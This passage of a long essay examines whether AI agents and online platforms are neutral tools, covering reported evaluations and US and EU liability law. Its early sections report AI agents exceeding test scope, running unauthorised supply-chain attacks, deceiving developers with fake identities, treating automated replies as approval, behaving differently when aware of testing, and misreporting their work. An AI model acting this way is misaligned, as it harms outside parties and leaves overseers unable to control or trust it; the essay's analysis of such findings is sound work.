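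As the researchers acknowledge, the safeguard that works best is also the least practical. A company would have to foresee each kind of cheating and attach a ban to each request, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one herself. The models are also old by now. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with its leading model in September, that Astra handles requests for help with fraud more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

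### Actions nobody asked for

The machine in the die-roll task did what its user wanted, but agents have also done things that nobody requested. The most detailed evidence comes from tests of hacking ability. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, told agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden "flag". The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

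AISI reported that most of the 122 runs went as intended, but in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 distinct actions beyond the limits of the test, some directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

AISI later tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out supply-chain attacks in a simulation. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

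The two newer models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test, which gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. Sol did so in 48.2 per cent of cases and Astra in none, according to Fast Company Middle East. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

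These results can all be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI based its scope test on an incident in July, when its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A model may behave well in situations that resemble a known failure and badly in others. OpenAI notes in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Astra also often recognises that it is being evaluated, so it may behave better in tests than elsewhere, as Transformer points out. This could also distort AISI's figures, since Astra may have noticed the simulation and acted differently because nothing was real. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Nadia therefore can't use any of these percentages to work out how often an agent would go too far with her lamps.

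Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Neither article says how often this happened.

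Inaccurate reports are particularly serious because they can hide actions the user did not choose. If Nadia's agent writes fake reviews and lists them under "improved customer feedback", she can't object to them, and she will probably give it the same instruction next month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to a passage of its system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

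### Should the user have given better instructions?

If Nadia had written "raise my sales honestly", the agent might have left the countdown out. The ban that Köbis and colleagues attached to users' messages is good evidence that clear instructions work. The instructions in AISI's first test may also have been unclear, because they named several forbidden systems but an agent with live internet access could reach many others. OpenAI describes the simulated networks as AISI's "intended" boundary, so the instructions may not have stated that boundary plainly.

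AISI checked this in its later test, where stricter instructions allowed attacks only on named local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. So clearer instructions may have helped, but they did not prevent every such attack.

Even if the agent obeyed every written limit, Nadia would still have the difficult job of thinking of every bad method in advance. Employers don't do this for human staff. They don't tell a new shop assistant not to forge letters from customers, and the lack of a rule would hardly excuse an assistant who did. The reply that users should give better instructions is fair when the user foresaw the risk and said nothing, but much less fair when foreseeing it would have required knowing the agent's weaknesses better than its maker did.

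### Is it only a malfunction?

Another reply is that an agent that exceeds its task is broken, and that broken machines don't have values, just as a car with faulty brakes isn't in favour of accidents. The software developer Simon Willison held the testers partly responsible. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their safeguards, which he thought made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

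He has a good point about the set-up, and tests without safeguards reveal more about a model than about the product people buy. But a result that surprises nobody is hard to call a malfunction. If someone who knows how these models work can predict that they will pursue a flag past the permitted limits, then by Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard the tendency is part of the design, whether or not anyone wanted it.

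Developers also try to make agents persistent. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remained difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Users get annoyed when an agent gives up easily, but an agent that never gives up may treat a prohibition as one more obstacle. Brakes involve no such trade-off, because engineers never have to sacrifice some stopping power to make them fail less often. When developers choose how persistent to make an agent, they are deciding how much risk other people should bear so that users can get more done.

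This doesn't mean that OpenAI approves of attacks, and Pitt could still insist that the program endorses nothing. But calling the behaviour a malfunction doesn't help the blame thesis, because a carpenter isn't responsible when the head flies off a well-kept hammer. OpenAI itself treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers that need separate safeguards.

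The user thesis is harder to refute, because a user who doesn't know what her agent might do is acting in ignorance. That defence weakens as the risks become public. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent seriously harms an outsider in one task out of 10,000 and that everybody knows it. A user who runs one task isn't obviously reckless, any more than a driver who accepts a small risk of hitting someone. But a million such tasks a day would harm 100 people a day, much as Morrow's skippers ruin a fishery that none of them wants to ruin. If the harm outweighed the good, the result would be bad even though no user was vicious or ignorant.

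### Refusing and asking first

A defender of the technology can answer that agents can also hold people back, as the human helpers who refused to cheat did and as a model does when it declines. A refusal may prevent more cheating than it seems to, because it often leaves the user to do the task herself, and 95 per cent of participants who reported their own rolls were honest. People who ask outright for cheating are presumably less honest than average, so the effect on them would be smaller.

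An agent that asks before acting could remove the moral cover that a vague instruction gives its user. If Nadia's agent asks whether it should write reviews under invented names, she has to decide about something she had avoided thinking about. About 75 per cent of participants were honest when they had to spell out each report, compared with 15 per cent when they set a dial, so a well-timed question might close much of that gap. Köbis and colleagues did not test such questions, and impatient users may approve whatever appears on the screen. The researchers did find that 74 per cent of participants would rather do such tasks themselves in future, and they suggest making that the default.

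A request for permission only restrains an agent if somebody considers it. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, yet they completed fewer attacks. A maker can also use these requests to shift responsibility to a user who clicks "approve" on a harmful step after approving forty harmless ones.

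An agent that weakens bad plans and helps with good ones may be very good, but it isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide which plans are bad. An agent that blocks every transfer of company files to outsiders will stop both an employee who wants to sell them and one who wants to show a regulator evidence of fraud. The employee's reasons make no difference unless the maker has designed the agent to consider them.

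An agent's mistakes also affect people with decent aims. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that an agent refuses 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the rest. It will turn away 18 people with bad intentions and about 20 with harmless ones. OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones, so better design can reduce both kinds of mistake. But designers still have to trade one against the other. An agent that refused nothing would mostly benefit people whose requests a human helper would have turned down.

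OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra's caution then extends to a wider range of requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. Two people could therefore type the same sentence with the same intention and get different answers. Someone OpenAI flagged by mistake might reasonably want to know why, and how to appeal.

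## In court: when makers say their product is a neutral tool

Makers decide how readily their products will go along with a harmful plan, and people who get hurt sometimes sue over that decision. Makers then use the blame thesis as a legal defence, arguing that the user did the harm and so should answer for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the idea more gently at a US Senate hearing in 2025, when he spoke of trusting adults "to be responsible with the tool". *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quotes him as an example of AI companies passing responsibility to their users. It makes the same complaint about ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, because the notice leaves the checking to the reader.

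### A shield for gun makers

The US Congress has written a version of the blame thesis into law. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 generally bars lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over harm caused by the criminal use of a gun. Congress's stated reason was that companies should not have to pay for the misuse of guns that work as designed.

Under the Act's exceptions, a victim can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone he should have known was dangerous, or a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. She can also sue over a defective design, for example if a pistol fires when dropped. But if someone fires the gun deliberately while committing a crime, the design exception treats his decision as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. A victim of such a shooting therefore cannot support a design claim with evidence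 like Braga and Cook's that the chance of dying depends on the gun's calibre.

The marketing exception has had more effect. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, nine families sued Remington, which made his rifle. They argued that its military-style advertising encouraged illegal violence. The Connecticut Supreme Court let that claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. The claim was about advertising, which could influence potential buyers' intentions in a way that the rifle's mechanism could not.

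Mexico argued more broadly that American gun makers knew some dealers supplied traffickers and kept selling through those dealers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales. Mexico had also pointed to models that seemed designed to appeal to cartels, but the justices replied that law-abiding people might like them too. Designers could make the same defense under Miller's principle about embodied values.

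### The menu and the comments box

Websites have a different defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A year earlier, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages partly because it removed some of them, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. Under Section 230, a site can still be liable for material it helped to create or develop.

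In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered what counts as helping. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. To register, users had to use menus to give their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then state which kinds of people they would live with. Housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

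The judges held that Section 230 did not protect the menus, because the site had written the questions and required the answers. It also did not protect the search system that used those answers to hide rooms from some people. It did protect a blank comment box, even though some users wrote racial preferences in it. The judges distinguished contributing to what makes content unlawful from providing "neutral tools" that people may use lawfully or unlawfully. For example, if someone types a racist query into an ordinary search engine, the engine has not helped make it racist. The site eventually won because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

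"Neutral" means something narrower in this test than in the philosophical debate. The comments box would still be neutral if it helped bigots find each other, as long as the site did nothing to make their comments discriminatory. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied the test to a discussion site that had recommended groups to a man and notified him when someone replied to his post about heroin. He bought contaminated heroin from another user and died. The court held that the recommendations and notifications were neutral tools because the site used them for every subject.

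Treating every subject alike is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a site wrote something unlawful, but a poor one for deciding whether the tool has a tendency of its own. A ranking that gives replies ten times the weight of likes applies the same formula to holiday photos and insults, and still moves the insults up.

### Whose speech is a recommendation?

The Supreme Court considered ranking algorithms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They described the algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and thought that matching the group's posts with users was not actively helping the group.

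The companies' indifference mattered because aiding an attack requires some conscious participation in it. A company can design a dangerous algorithm even if it is indifferent to what the algorithm promotes. But the decision in *Taamneh* did not depend on whether the companies had done so, and the justices did not interpret Section 230.

A year later, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different view of recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's For You feed had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a dangerous challenge, and she died attempting it. The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which protects companies from liability for other people's information, did not bar the claim. They stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video, and suggested that TikTok might have been more like a repository of other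 people's videos if she had. The ruling let her mother's case continue without deciding whether TikTok was at fault.

The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same summer. In that case, technology companies argued that choosing and arranging posts is expression protected by the First Amendment, and a majority of the justices broadly agreed. But they did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without any standards of the company's own.

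The more a ranking reflects the company's judgement rather than just users' clicks, the more it resembles the company's speech and the less it resembles a neutral tool, so platforms seem to weaken one defence by relying on the other. But they can reasonably reply that publishers normally select and arrange what other people write, so Section 230, which protects websites from being treated as publishers, may cover ranking. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit accepted this argument and rejected a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Federal appeals courts therefore disagree about how far Section 230 protects recommendations.

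### The addiction trials

Plaintiffs can also sue over a product's design. Snapchat once offered a filter that printed a user's speed on a photo, and some users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a crash soon after one of them opened the filter. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed the parents of two of the men to sue because their claim was about Snap's own design, not anything a user had posted.

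Lawyers now argue the same way for young people who say social media addicted them. The first trial ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, Kaley, was 20 and had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. Jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*.

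The jurors found by a majority that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of dangers the companies knew about. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. In June, the judge refused both companies a new trial, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

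Separating design from content makes these cases possible, but the separation is somewhat artificial, because an endless feed keeps a child up at night only if it shows things the child wants to see. Still, a company can remove autoplay without removing any videos, so a jury can sensibly ask what autoplay adds.

Meta also argued that Kaley's difficulties came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which can be true even when there are other causes. But in California, conduct normally does not count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so Meta's argument was still relevant.

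The settlements that followed were much larger than the verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states and territories up to $18 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the total at $17.1 billion. Meta also faces penalties of $942 million in New Mexico over harm to children, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). A further $25 billion penalty there concerns privacy and hate speech, not addiction. Meta said it would appeal that penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

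Settlements also ended the second Los Angeles trial, where Snap was due to defend its app before a jury for the first time. *Snap settles lawsuits over alleged addictive Snapchat design* (UA.News) reports that the next group of test cases should begin in March 2027. In August the Ninth Circuit let the federal suits go ahead without ruling on Section 230. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 2,400 of these suits, while *Meta, TikTok, Google Must Face 3,000+ Addiction Lawsuits* (Katz, 2026) counts more than 3,000.

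### When the user harms somebody else

Kaley sued over harm to herself, but people have also sued platforms over harm done by a user to others. In May 2022, a teenager who had absorbed white supremacist ideas online shot and killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. Survivors and bereaved families sued the platforms he had used, arguing that addictive design had helped to radicalise him. A trial judge let the case continue, but an appeals court dismissed it in 2025 by three votes to two. Goldman explains in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the majority relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

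In November 2026, New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but for other reasons. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the majority thought the families' claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan did not identify addictive features clearly enough. It also thought the claims against the other companies, including Meta, YouTube, Snap and Reddit, did not adequately allege that the shooting was a reasonably foreseeable result of the design. The majority did not decide whether Section 230 would have protected this second group. The dissenting judges would have let some claims proceed.

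Judge Caitlin Halligan, in the majority, wrote that users directly harmed by an addictive design might have a claim, but she distinguished them from people whom those users go on to hurt. The families' lawyer, John Elmore, objected that this reasoning would let the gunman sue over his addiction but not let his victims sue. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for free expression online and had supported dismissal, replied with the blame thesis, arguing through its legal fellow that responsibility rests with the gunman.

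Elmore's objection is strong on grounds of fairness, because the people who suffer most when a product escalates a cruel intention are usually not its users. The majority's answer depends on what "foreseeable" means. No company could have predicted that this teenager would attack this shop, but a company might well predict that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will act on what a feed keeps showing them. If courts require makers to foresee the specific attack, makers will rarely be liable for rare harms, however regularly these occur. If it is enough to foresee that some users will act this way, nearly every large platform could foresee nearly every crime, and the families would still need evidence that a different design would have made a difference.

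### Is a chatbot a product?

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker has a harder time arguing that the words came from somebody else. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company relied on the First Amendment instead. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to a character on the company's app.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech and that its users had a right to receive it. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the output was speech. In January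 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury or higher court considered either question.

OpenAI has relied directly on the blame thesis in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective. They say that it validated Adam's despair and encouraged him, that OpenAI designed it to build emotional dependence, and that its safeguards failed to end conversations that OpenAI's own systems had flagged.

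OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributed any harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also said that its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than a hundred times. In November 2026 Hindustan Times still listed the case among the lawsuits facing the company.

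"Unforeseeable" matters most in that list, because American makers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee. When many teenagers use a service, a rule against unaccompanied minors is weak evidence that the company didn't expect any. OpenAI's repeated referrals to help are better evidence that it took the danger seriously, but they also show it had foreseen such conversations.

Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT contributed to violence against third parties, as the Buffalo families said of social media. One suit alleges that it deepened the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. These claims will face the same difficulty over foreseeability, but a plaintiff with a record of the conversation can at least show what ChatGPT wrote to the user. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state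 attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI, many with claims similar to those Meta had just settled.

### The safer design that was not sold

Erling Larsen sued General Motors after a head-on collision drove the steering column of his Chevrolet Corvair into his head. The company argued that it had no duty to make cars safe in a collision because nobody intends them for that use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court disagreed because collisions are foreseeable, whatever a car's intended use. It held that the company could be liable, but only for injuries beyond those Larsen would probably have suffered with a safer design.

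This is the legal version of the baseline question. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential statement of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. California courts can weigh how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

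Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people in distress would fare as follows.

| What they use | People who come to serious harm |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 12 |
| The chatbot as sold | 12 |
| The same chatbot with better safeguards | 9 |

The maker can truthfully say that its product harms nobody, since 12 people would have been harmed anyway, but another design it could have sold would have spared three of them. A defender of the maker might answer that failing to rescue someone is different from hurting them. Product law does not always accept that distinction. American courts have let people sue over smoke alarms that failed, even though an alarm that never sounds leaves a family no worse off than having no alarm.

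The table also shows why such cases are hard to win. On these figures alone, there is a 3 in 12 chance that the better design would have prevented any given person's harm. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that this chance is more than half, so all 12 could lose even though the better design would have protected three of them. Chat logs or medical records may raise the odds for a particular person. States that sue for penalties under consumer protection law often avoid the problem, because they don't have to trace each injury to the design.

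It is easier to show that a safer design is feasible for software than for a bridge, because a written instruction can be enough to change a chatbot's behaviour, as it was for Naveed and Fain. The harm a safeguard might do is more contentious, because one that ends conversations about suicide could also cut off a novelist, or a frightened teenager who has nobody else to talk to.

### Europe's new rules

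The European Union has made some of these arguments unnecessary. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. People can claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of private data without proving that the maker was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

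When judging whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, courts must consider foreseeable use and the effects of any ability to learn after release. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court presumes it unless the maker proves otherwise. This could help the people in the table, but it is not yet clear how judges will treat a one-in-four chance. Makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence.

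The directive takes almost the opposite position from the American gun law on harm that a third party helps to cause. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's share does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The victim's own fault can reduce it, so a maker could still argue misuse against someone in Adam Raine's position. The directive does not treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful advice is a defect in software or only bad information, a distinction close to the one Judge Conway drew in Florida.

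### Whose responsibility shrinks?

Pitt defends neutrality partly because he fears that people will otherwise blame their tools. "Machines don't make you do anything", he writes in a passage that Miller quotes. Miller answers that claiming neutrality can also be an excuse, since weapon companies escape responsibility by saying they only supply neutral tools.

Both fears assume that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that holding one party more responsible makes another less so. Damages are divided this way. When the Los Angeles jury assigned 70 per cent to Meta, only 30 per cent was left for YouTube. But moral blame does not have to be shared out like this. If a shopkeeper sells a knife to a man who has just said he will stab his brother, the shopkeeper has done something terrible, but the customer is no less guilty of the stabbing. Similarly, holding a platform partly responsible for the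 Buffalo shooting would not excuse the gunman.

A user is less to blame when the maker's conduct deceives her or weakens her ability to judge. Ruth is less to blame for a cruel message to her sister if a chatbot persuaded her that her sister deserved it. Users' and makers' responsibility can also compete for attention in public debate. Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, but they cite research on climate change suggesting that talk about personal conduct crowds out talk about companies and governments.

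New technology can also give makers new duties. Miller gives the example of sprint races, which judges used to decide by eye. Once photo-finish cameras were available, judging a race responsibly included using one. By the same reasoning, a company that can cheaply test how a chatbot affects troubled users may have a duty to run those tests, even though makers of earlier tools had no such duty.

None of this shows that courts should make inventors pay. Morrow's worries about foresight and liability still apply. An invention's effects can depend on other inventions that do not exist yet, and he worries that liability would discourage engineers. The Center for Democracy & Technology similarly predicts that platforms liable for their recommendations would suppress controversial discussion.

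These are good reasons not to hold the Wright brothers liable for air raids. They are weaker reasons to reject design-defect claims, which compare one version of a product with another. Morrow himself suspects that people can more often predict which of several designs will do best than whether an invention will make the world worse. A company that runs a chatbot also sees some of its effects and can change it the following week, which aviation pioneers could not do with aeroplanes they had sold.

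Liability might still discourage companies from studying their products' risks, because the Los Angeles jurors held it against Meta and YouTube that they had known about theirs. Courts can limit this effect by also holding companies responsible for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed.
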